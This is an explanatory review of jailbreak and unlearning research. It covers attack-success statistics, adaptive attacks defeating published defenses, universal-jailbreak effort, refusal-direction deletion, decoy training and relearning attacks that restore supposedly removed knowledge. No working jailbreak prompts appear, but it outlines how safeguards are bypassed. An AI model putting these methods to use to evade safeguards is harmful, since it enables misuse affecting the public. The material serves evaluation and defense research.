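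A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a real floor would consist of requests whose *p* is too small for an attack to succeed in any realistic number of attempts. Only running the same attack on an oracle model could then show whether the behavior is absent.

### Two defenses with nearly the same losses

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a defense's weakness can vary from request to request. They attacked Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, with 100 requests disguised as programming tasks, trying each one 100 times. One defense, SAGE, tells the model to assess a request before answering it. The other, LlamaGuard-3-8B, is a separate classifier that reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. The last column shows what the single-request formula would predict if all 100 requests had the same *p*.

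| Defense | Single attempts that failed | Requests broken in 100 attempts | Prediction with equal *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.77% | 12 | 21 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 95.56% | 10 | 99 |

Rounding the first rate to 99.8 percent, as the paper's main text does, lowers the prediction from 21 to 18. Per attempt, attacks succeeded about 19 times as often against the classifier as against SAGE, yet the two lost about the same number of requests. Zhang and colleagues say the difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank them.

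The rates imply roughly 23 successes under SAGE, or about two for each broken request, and 444 under the classifier, or about 44 for each. The classifier's failures are concentrated in a few requests that get through repeatedly. In a run with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, it passed 10 requests on all 100 attempts, 86 on none, and 4 on some. Because the prompt stayed the same across attempts, the verdict changed only through slight randomness in the classifier.

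More attempts against SAGE would probably break more requests. A request that broke only once or twice in 100 attempts could easily have survived, and some that survived could easily have broken. In an earlier version of the SAGE test on Gemma, rerunning the whole experiment on different hardware with a new random seed changed the number of broken requests from 15 to 8. But repeating the same prompts against the classifier should add little, and its curve should look much like one with a floor.

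That floor comes from a filter that checks the same text a hundred times, not from the model's knowledge, and it goes away when the text changes. When Zhang and colleagues reworded each request afresh before disguising it, the number that broke Llama-3.1-8B despite the classifier rose from 13 to 57. SAGE also appeared to have a floor, because random character changes produced no success in 10,000 attempts on Gemma and on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. The programming disguise then broke 15 of the same 100 requests on Gemma and 22 on Qwen2.5-7B, so a flat curve is evidence only about the attack that was tested.

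Many of these successes were also of low quality. Under SAGE, the disguise worked on 67 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 24 of them drew a reply with specific, usable details. On Gemma, counting only such replies lowers the number from 15 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to extend their curves beyond 100 attempts with the Beta model. A large share of their requests had never broken, and a Beta distribution cannot assign positive probability to exactly zero, so they added some there, but the model still failed to fit. For Llama-3.1-8B under SAGE, it gave 55 percent success at 100 attempts, where they had measured 67 percent, and 64.5 percent at 1,000, still below the rate measured at 100. They attribute the failure to the shape of the remaining distribution, in which some requests break nearly every time and a long tail rarely breaks, and they draw no conclusion about larger budgets.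 They added the probability at zero to fit the data, so it is not evidence that those requests were unbreakable.

### No success in *n* attempts

If *n* attempts at a request all fail, the true *p* is probably small, and one can calculate how small. A given *p* produces *n* straight failures with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ruling out every *p* for which this is below 5 percent leaves

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

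After 100 failures, *p* could still be 3 percent, and after 10,000 it could still be 0.03 percent. At 0.03 percent, an attacker would need about 3,300 attempts on average to succeed. Showing that *p* is below one in a million takes about three million failed attempts, and no number of failures can show that it is zero.

The same arithmetic applies to whole requests. Using a slightly stricter confidence level, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack that breaks none of 100 requests might still break up to 3.6 percent of all such requests. Schaeffer and colleagues faced this limit when they estimated the tail that governs the power law, because *n* attempts are too few to distinguish between values of *p* from zero to 1/*n*. They count how many requests fall into that range and choose a distribution that puts the same total there. This gives better forecasts, but they have to assume the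 shape of the tail inside the range, including how many requests have a *p* of exactly zero.

### Is it really a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law with a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. For jailbreaks, each request has a baseline barrier to a harmful answer, and each random change to the prompt adds another random barrier. Averaged over these changes, an attempt on a given request succeeds with probability *p* = e^(−*E*), where the effective barrier *E* follows a bell curve across requests. This implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the failure rate eventually falls faster than any fixed power of *N*.

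To test this, Biroli attacked two Qwen models on 400 requests, with up to 10,000 random changes per request. Most of the changes added noise to the vectors that represent the prompt, which requires a copy of the model. The local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, and showed no sign of leveling off. Predictions of the share of unbroken requests, based on the first 100 changes, were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model of Feng and colleagues. Other researchers had reported that the power law turns into exponential decay after many attempts. Biroli attributes this to the finite list of requests, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve depends on that request alone, as in the last row of the invented example with three groups.

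A rising exponent is the opposite of what a floor would produce, so the averages for these two models showed no sign of a floor. However, the absolute level of the result depends on the judge. In a human audit of one model's replies, only 14 percent of those the main judge had marked as harmful were harmful. With stricter labels the exponent still rose, but up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. Biroli's model treats these as requests with high barriers, and estimates that reaching the hardest one would take about 20,000 attempts for one of the two tested models. Nobody ran the attack that far, and the data would look the same if a few of those requests had a *p* of zero.

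### Rare behavior among many users

A developer releasing a chatbot has to expect millions of people to send it different prompts, and one very effective prompt may be enough to cause harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how effective the best of *n* prompts will be from a much smaller sample of prompts. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

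For each prompt they calculate *p*, the probability that it leads to the unwanted output, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), which stretches out the small values. Theory suggests that for high scores the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows

log(share above ψ) ≈ *a*·ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting the share to 1/*n* then gives the score to expect from the best of *n* prompts. They tested the method on prompts asking Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the best of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, the method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

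This approach partly avoids the limit of 3/*n*. Jones and colleagues mostly calculate *p* from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of a chosen harmful sentence, so they can measure a *p* of one in a billion without making a billion attempts. Someone with access to an oracle could calculate the same number for the oracle and compare the two. But the probability of a single sentence doesn't capture the probability of a behavior, because the model could give the same information in many other words. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, and an adaptive attacker, who changes tactics after each failure, breaks that assumption.

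### Long prompts instead of many attempts

An attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare output, since the right prompt may make it common. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about this, which people often summarize as saying that a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior with a probability above zero. The proof needs four premises.

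1. Every sentence has a true score for the behavior in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
2. The model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, P = *w*·P₋ + (1 − *w*)·P₊, where the weight *w* may be tiny but is above zero.
3. The badly behaved part stays bad after every prompt: its average score is never above some negative number γ.
4. The two parts remain distinguishable. In text written by P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than *d* on average on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

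It follows that for any small ε there is a prompt after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most about

(1/*d*)·[log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. The mechanism is Bayes' rule. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the text comes from the bad part are *w*/(1 − *w*) multiplied by P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*). If the prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋, each one multiplies the odds by roughly e^*d*, and after enough of them the model writes almost exactly as P₋ would.

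Suppose *w* is one in a billion, *d* is 5 and ε is 0.01. A six-sentence prompt is then enough, while repeating a neutral prompt would take about a billion attempts to produce a one-in-a-billion output. If *w* is one in a billion billion, a ten-sentence prompt is enough. Under these premises, making a behavior a billion times rarer adds only four sentences to the prompt, but it multiplies the number of attempts needed with a neutral prompt by about a billion.

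Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, an early chat model from Meta. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted personality trait and prompted the original model with the copy's sentences. The original model's behavior shifted after about three sentences, as their estimates of *w* and *d* predicted. The experiment supports the mechanism for dispositions, but it did not involve hidden knowledge, and the fine-tuned copy is only a proxy for P₋.

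**The mixture premise requires more than a nonzero probability, which every text has.** The theorem needs one fixed *w* that works for texts of every length, so the model must give any text at least *w* times the probability that P₋ gives it. Let P₋ be an expert who writes accurate virology. If a model never learned virology, the probability it gives the expert's text falls further below P₋'s with every sentence, unless it can learn the subject from the prompt. A *w* small enough for one page is then too large for ten, and no *w* above zero works for all lengths. A model that learned virology and was then trained to refuse fits the premise much better. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that prompts can elicit hard-to-find behaviors, but it doesn't extend to absent ones.

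**A finite context helps only in extreme cases.** Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. With *d* = 5, however, a window of 1,000 sentences protects only against behaviors whose *w* is below about 10^(−2,000). For Llama models, they estimate that *w* is between roughly 10^(−8) and 10^(−13), and *d* between 5 and 20. The limit would matter if the two parts were hard to tell apart. With a *d* of 0.01 and a *w* of one in a billion, the upper bound on the prompt length needed is about 2,700 sentences, though a shorter prompt might work.

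**Outside filters are not part of P.** The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights, and a filter can make the probability of an output exactly zero. A filter may also detect the prompts that the proof constructs, since they consist of badly behaved text. Wolf and colleagues analyze one kind of outside check, in which the system generates *n* replies and shows the user the best-behaved one. This adds only log(*n*)/*d* sentences to the bound, or about one and a half for a thousand replies when *d* is 5. But such a system always shows a reply, and once the prompt has made the model behave badly, all thousand replies are likely to be bad. A filter can withhold all of them, so the attacker also has to find a prompt and a reply that the filter misclassifies. The theorem gives no bound on how much effort that takes.

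## What jailbreak defenses change in a model

A filter can stop a harmful reply without changing the model that produced it. Refusal training and circuit breaking change the model's weights and could in principle delete the harmful behavior, but the evidence suggests that both leave most of it in place.

### Refusal is shallow

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request. Changing those tokens can be enough to produce a refusal, because even a model with no safety training will usually go on refusing if its reply begins with "I cannot". But if a chat model's reply begins with agreement, the later tokens are much as they would have been before the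 training.

This shows where refusal happens, but not whether the underlying ability survives. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, come closer to testing whether it does. They removed refusals from two small open-weight models by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for harmful replies), by fine-tuning on prewritten harmful replies, or by deleting from the weights a single direction, a pattern of activations that accompanies refusal. On a scale of harmful compliance from 1 to 5, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.04 and 1.60 on two sets of requests. The altered versions all scored between 4.59 and 4.98, but they differed in what they lost besides refusal.

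| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | School math | Coding | Recognition of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 85.4% | Intact |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 84.1% | About the same as the original |
| Refusal direction deleted | 69.4% | 84.8% | Partly lost |
| Fine-tuning on harmful replies | 9.1% | 34.8% | Mostly lost |

Deleting a direction adds no knowledge to a model, so the harmful replies must have come from abilities that refusal training had left intact. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. They gave the model 64 harmful requests and a score for each of its replies, but no sample answers, and a model can't learn a subject from a few scores.

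Fine-tuning was the worst of the three for an attacker who wants usable answers. The model complied with nearly every request but could no longer do school math, so a model can score near 5 on compliance even when the quality of its answers has collapsed.

### Jailbroken models still recognize harm

The last column of the table comes from a separate test. Kabir and Tiganj showed each model harmful requests and asked whether the requests broke the rules, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse them, and how much practical help with harm was being requested. The models altered by reinforcement learning gave about the same judgments as the originals but complied with the same requests when asked directly, so their training had stopped those judgments from leading to refusal.

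Kabir and Tiganj partly restored that link by having the models reason more before answering. When they put an instruction to reflect on safety standards before each harmful request, compliance in the models altered by reinforcement learning fell almost to the level of the original models. It fell much less in the fine-tuned models, which had lost most of the judgment that reflection relies on. The instruction doesn't hinder an attacker who has the weights and can leave it out, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can add it to every request.

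Jailbreaks that use only prompts also seem to leave the model's recognition of harmful content intact. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* traces their effect to attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Successful attacks suppressed certain heads in the early layers, while heads in the middle layers continued to respond to harmful content. Using those middle-layer activations to detect harmful requests, with no further training, worked about as well as dedicated safety models on most benchmarks. Filters could use them to help catch requests that the model fails to refuse. The detection results don't prove that the model has any dangerous knowledge, because it can recognize a harmful request without being able to fulfill it.

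### The same model with and without a filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with filters that hand certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 only because its filters detect the subject and pass the work on, rather than because anything was removed from the weights.

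Handing the request to a weaker model has an advantage over refusing it, because an attacker who talks Opus 4.8 into complying gets only what Opus 4.8 can do. The request has to get past the filter to reach the stronger model. SecurityWeek describes the filter as operating separately from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals doesn't switch the filter off. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

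OpenAI's safeguards show the same gap within one model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4 percent of security tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit when it ran with ordinary access, and 92 percent when it ran with access through Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access program for defenders. Organizations that pass vetting can get this capability by applying, while everyone else has to get past the safeguards.

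Those safeguards work in stages. A fast classifier flags messages about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model then reasons about the flagged content and blocks the most dangerous replies. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers read Astra's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it.

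### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Researchers often test a new defense with a fixed list of old jailbreaks, most of which they already know don't work against it or can train the model to refuse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got rates above 90 percent against most of the defenses, and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled an automatic judge.

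| Defense | What it changes | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | The prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | The weights | 100% |
| StruQ | The weights | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | The weights | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Nothing in the model (separate filter) | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Nothing in the model (separate filter) | 71% |
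| Data Sentinel | Nothing in the model (hidden test of the input) | Every case tested |
| MELON | Nothing in the model (second run as a check) | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent, and old attacks on the two defenses in the first row succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. The result for circuit breakers matters most here because Zou and colleagues had described the method as removing the ability to produce harmful output. If prompts alone can bring out every harmful behavior on a standard test, the method did not remove that ability.

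Only two of the 12 tests, those of RPO and circuit breakers, were about jailbreaks. The other 10 were about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for its user. A successful prompt injection usually gets the model to do something it can obviously do, such as deleting a file, so it doesn't show whether the model has hidden knowledge.

The study also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to elicit bad behavior. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say they wanted to know only whether each defense works. They also gave their attack on the filters the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a company doesn't have to reveal. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret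 helped the defender fairly little.

Human attackers did better than automated ones. More than 500 participants in an online contest broke the defenses in every scenario they tried. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues could compare the two directly, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded 100 percent of the time.

The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* explains why defenses are harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. Image classifiers have one standard attack, gradient descent on the input, and an expert can tell within two days whether a new defense works. Even so, researchers wrote thousands of papers on the problem and made little progress. For language models, no function equals 1 when a reply explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and text doesn't allow the small continuous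 adjustments that gradient descent relies on.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

For deployed systems, the most useful measure of a defense is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

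Part of the difference is that the expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for the second. Almost all of the 7 hours went into finding that attack, which is the one-time cost *F*. Once the institute has a universal jailbreak, it can extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. So the defense made the attack harder to find without making the answers much worse. At an assumed $200 an hour, *F* would be about $1,400, although few people have the necessary skill, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

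The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Progress has been uneven. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. More capable models weren't noticeably safer, and capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Robustness seems to depend on how much effort the company put into its defenses.

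Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the defenses that the institute credits for the progress in biology. They are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people act as attackers, but refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percent but required 23.7 percent more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, found one universal jailbreak.

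Testers spent more than 1,700 hours red-teaming the successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), without finding a universal jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, the 3/*n* rule for failed attempts would put the expected time to find one above roughly 570 hours. But testers differ greatly in skill, and a new idea can make all the earlier hours irrelevant. In February 2026, a month after that paper, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

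| Date | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Unnamed system | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Six months later | Unnamed system | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| January 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak for all questions |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | A handful of jailbreaks |
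| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 200,000 GPU-hours, a partial count | Some jailbreaks, which OpenAI patched |

The Fable 5 figure comes from SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. In Anthropic's automated tests, attackers had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked them. They succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, tested the same two models against attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Both resisted most attacks, but the study concludes that the remaining weakness is larger than the overall averages suggest.

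OpenAI says it is trying to make jailbreaks hard to find. In its card for Astra, it acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning, and says it aims to force attackers to spend considerable time and effort. OpenAI tested the model without filters on adversarial prompts written to break its predecessors.

| Prompts about | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
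|---|---|---|
| Severe biological harm | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison favors Astra because the prompts targeted older models, though half came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Adversarial training made Astra's refusals more robust without reducing its ability to hack. The same model refused 91.5 percent of the hacking prompts and completed 92 percent of the exploit tasks for trusted users.

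The GPU-hours are harder to interpret, partly because the total doesn't show how long the first success took. OpenAI used more than 700,000 of them to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and the 200,000 for Astra cover only one part of the testing. Astra's attackers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which makes the search easier than it would be for an outsider. Four outside firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

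Jailbreaking the best-defended systems now takes more effort, most clearly in biology, where the time needed rose from minutes to hours. The 2026 results also suggest an increase, but they can't be compared directly with the institute's 7 hours because they count total effort rather than the time to a first success. They are also not uniform. Digital Watch reports that the institute's testers found a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

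The institute lists OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, among the measures that preceded the progress. Companies introduced it alongside new filters and faster patching, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the rise in expert hours.

### Decoys

A defense can also let the attack appear to succeed. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models so that they tend to produce a decoy when refusal fails. The decoy sounds harmful but is useless in practice. The name comes from computer security, where a honeypot is a fake target set up for hackers.

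Most automatic judges mistake decoys for harmful replies. An ensemble of judges marked 90.6 percent of decoys as harmful, compared with 93.3 percent of genuinely harmful replies. Human raters scored how usable the replies were on a scale from 0 to 4, giving the harmful ones an average of 3.38 and the decoys 1.50.

The training makes both kinds of reply less likely, but adds a term that ranks the decoy above the real answer. Write *s*(*y*) for the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of reply *y*. The added term is

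loss = −log σ(β·[*s*(decoy) − *s*(harmful reply) − *m*])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, *m* is the margin by which the decoy should win, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss is small when the decoy is much more probable than the real answer.

Simko and colleagues added this term to two defenses, one of them circuit breaking, and attacked two models in two ways. Average attack success fell in seven of the eight settings, and the average drop across all eight was about 12 points. The exception was Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers, where the success rate of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning rose from 47.4 to 54.6 percent. On Qwen-3 8B, human raters' usability scores for the replies that the same attacker obtained fell from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breakers and from 2.43 to 1.71 with the other defense.

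The attack success rate can rise even when a defense makes successful attacks less useful. In one comparison, the strongest version of the preference raised the rate from 58 to 66 percent according to a common judge, but the share of those successes with usable content fell from 58 to 43 percent. Someone looking only at the success rate would conclude that the defense had made the model more dangerous.

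Decoys leave low-quality answers easy to elicit but make high-quality ones harder to get. The attacker has to check each reply, which adds work every time the attack is used, not just when finding it. An expert may notice that a step makes no sense, but a novice, who needs the model's help most, may not. Software can do some of the checking. Simko and colleagues used an open-weight model as a stricter judge, and it marked 78 percent of the harmful replies and 36 percent of the decoys as usable. If half of an attacker's replies were decoys, keeping only those that passed this judge would raise the share of harmful replies from 50 to about 68 percent.

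Decoy training doesn't make the model refuse, and it probably leaves the real answers in the weights. It gave no consistent protection when the attacker bypassed ordinary text and optimized the model's input vectors directly for usable content.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that none of this matters if an attack takes more effort than any real attacker will put in. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about biological weapons. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer of defense. Repeated attempts also give its monitors more chances to notice the account and restrict or ban it. The AI Security Institute adds that strong safeguards on the leading systems can give people time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

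The argument depends on the company keeping control of the model, so it doesn't cover open-weight models, which the institute has found harder to defend.

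## Relearning attacks on unlearned models

A relearning attack can show that unlearning failed, provided the tester chooses training data that could not have taught the model the answers. If the model can then answer the questions again, the knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

### Relearning one fact to recover another

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger tested unlearning with facts that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. Suppose a model goes through unlearning for both dates, and a tester then teaches it the Pac-Man date again. If the model can then also give the year Juan Carlos became king, unlearning hadn't removed that fact.

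They ran this test on Llama 3 8B in four steps.

1. They divided a set of independent facts into five groups of 157.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all five groups.
3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on four of the groups, 628 facts in total, which they call T.
4. They tested the model on the remaining 157 facts, which they call V.

If unlearning only taught the model a broad habit, such as not giving dates for historical events, breaking the habit for the events in T should also break it for those in V. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. They ran each test with two choices of V, tried six learning rates, and kept the one that recovered the most.

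Three of their data sets contain facts that models pick up in pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU and questions from WMDP. Many WMDP questions were unsuitable because they repeat one another in different words or depend on the same piece of information. Deeb and Roger therefore discarded about three quarters of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. They measured the result with

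recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format helps both models. On pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Each unlearned model had kept at least 95 percent of its accuracy on other material.

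The ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge the model recovered, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 70 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent. Counting only the points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, the model would have recovered 81 percent of the original knowledge.

Training on T may have taught the model something about V, so Deeb and Roger checked for this with a fourth data set of random names paired with random years of birth. A model that had never seen these birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on V after training on T, so T taught it very little about V. They couldn't run the same check on the real facts, because Llama 3 was already trained on text about the events. Some leakage is possible there, but it would have to be very large to explain an 88 percent recovery.

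### Where the attack failed, and a harder test

The only result in favor of unlearning also came from the birthdays. The people are fictional, so Deeb and Roger first had to fine-tune the model on the birthdays. After unlearning with RMU, retraining on T again recovered most of the facts. But after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, and guessing gives at least 25 percent.

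Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, and that this makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more effective than it is on the knowledge that matters for safety. But the result comes from a single data set and was sensitive to its details. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts. A reviewer asked about the duplicates, and the result changed when Deeb and Roger removed them.

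When V doesn't come back, the facts may be gone, or the model may still store them but suppress each one separately, so that recovering the facts in T doesn't recover the rest. To test whether their attack could recover facts suppressed this way, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still stored the facts. They fine-tuned the first half of its layers on birthdays until it got 98 percent right. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so unlearning couldn't remove the knowledge in the first half. They also made the model retain some other birthdays, so it couldn't suppress birthdays in general.

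This model got 35 percent of the unlearned birthdays right and 82 percent of the ones it was supposed to keep. Retraining on T quickly raised its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 percent. The attack can therefore undo fairly fine-grained hiding, but Deeb and Roger expect it could fail on a model that hides each fact in a different place, such as a different layer.

Unlearning methods might also fail because they have to spare the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger tested this by relaxing the requirement. On the historical dates, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept had fallen to 25 percent. Accuracy on the unlearned dates was still high after retraining on T, so the stronger unlearning had damaged the model without deleting the dates. Even with no retain term in the unlearning loss, retraining often restored accuracy.

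### Two students of the same oracle

Splitting facts into T and V doesn't work for abilities such as arithmetic or reading Korean, because training on some examples improves performance on all the others. Lee and colleagues tested abilities by comparing models with oracle models, which were practical to train because the models were tiny. One model had 100 million parameters (individual weights) and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Its oracle was trained only on the English. In a second pair, only one model had learned multiplication and division.

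Lee and colleagues then tried to test unlearning under the best possible conditions. Ordinary methods can only approximate how an oracle would respond, but here the oracle was available, so they fine-tuned the original model to copy the oracle's outputs on both the retain set and the forget set. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next token, and it fell almost to zero. They trained a second model the same way, but started it from random weights.

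The two students now behaved almost exactly like the oracle. Lee and colleagues trained all three on the forget set for 500 steps at each of several learning rates.

| Model | Starting weights | Match with the oracle's outputs | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | – | Slow |
| First student | Original model | Almost perfect | Much faster than the oracle |
| Second student | Random | Almost perfect | About as slow as the oracle |

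The ratio R is close to 1 for the second student and far below 1 for the first. This held at every learning rate, for both Korean and arithmetic. The second student's slow relearning also suggests that distillation, which trains a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs, could be a remedy.

A test that measures only outputs on these texts must give both students nearly the same score, even though one still has a large head start in Korean, so passing it can't establish that the ability is absent. Training can leave that head start in place because once a student's outputs match the oracle's, the loss is close to zero and the weights stop changing, whatever else they contain. Some other prompt might still expose the difference between the students, but a tester would have to find it, and failing to find one wouldn't establish absence either.

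Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for leftovers of this kind without retraining. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish passages the model had memorized from close paraphrases it hadn't. After they trained a model to imitate one that had never memorized the text, it no longer recited the text, but the probe still reached an accuracy of 0.922. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests, because on one of their models the best of several layers reached 0.929 about one time in twenty even when they shuffled the labels. The result fits what Lee and colleagues found but doesn't add much to it.

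### Ten examples

Tests with prompts and tests with retraining can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested models unlearned with eight methods on altered WMDP-Bio questions. ELM failed when they put irrelevant text before the question, with accuracy rising from around 30 percent to 57.3 percent. RMU's scores hardly changed, and Jang and colleagues describe its knowledge removal as robust.

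Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of the same base model, Zephyr-7B, on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and by definition excludes the hazardous material. They did the same to a model unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimization), which fine-tunes the model to make the forget set's answers less likely, and to one trained only to refuse. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 percent.

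| Method | Before the attack | After ten retain-set examples | After five forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

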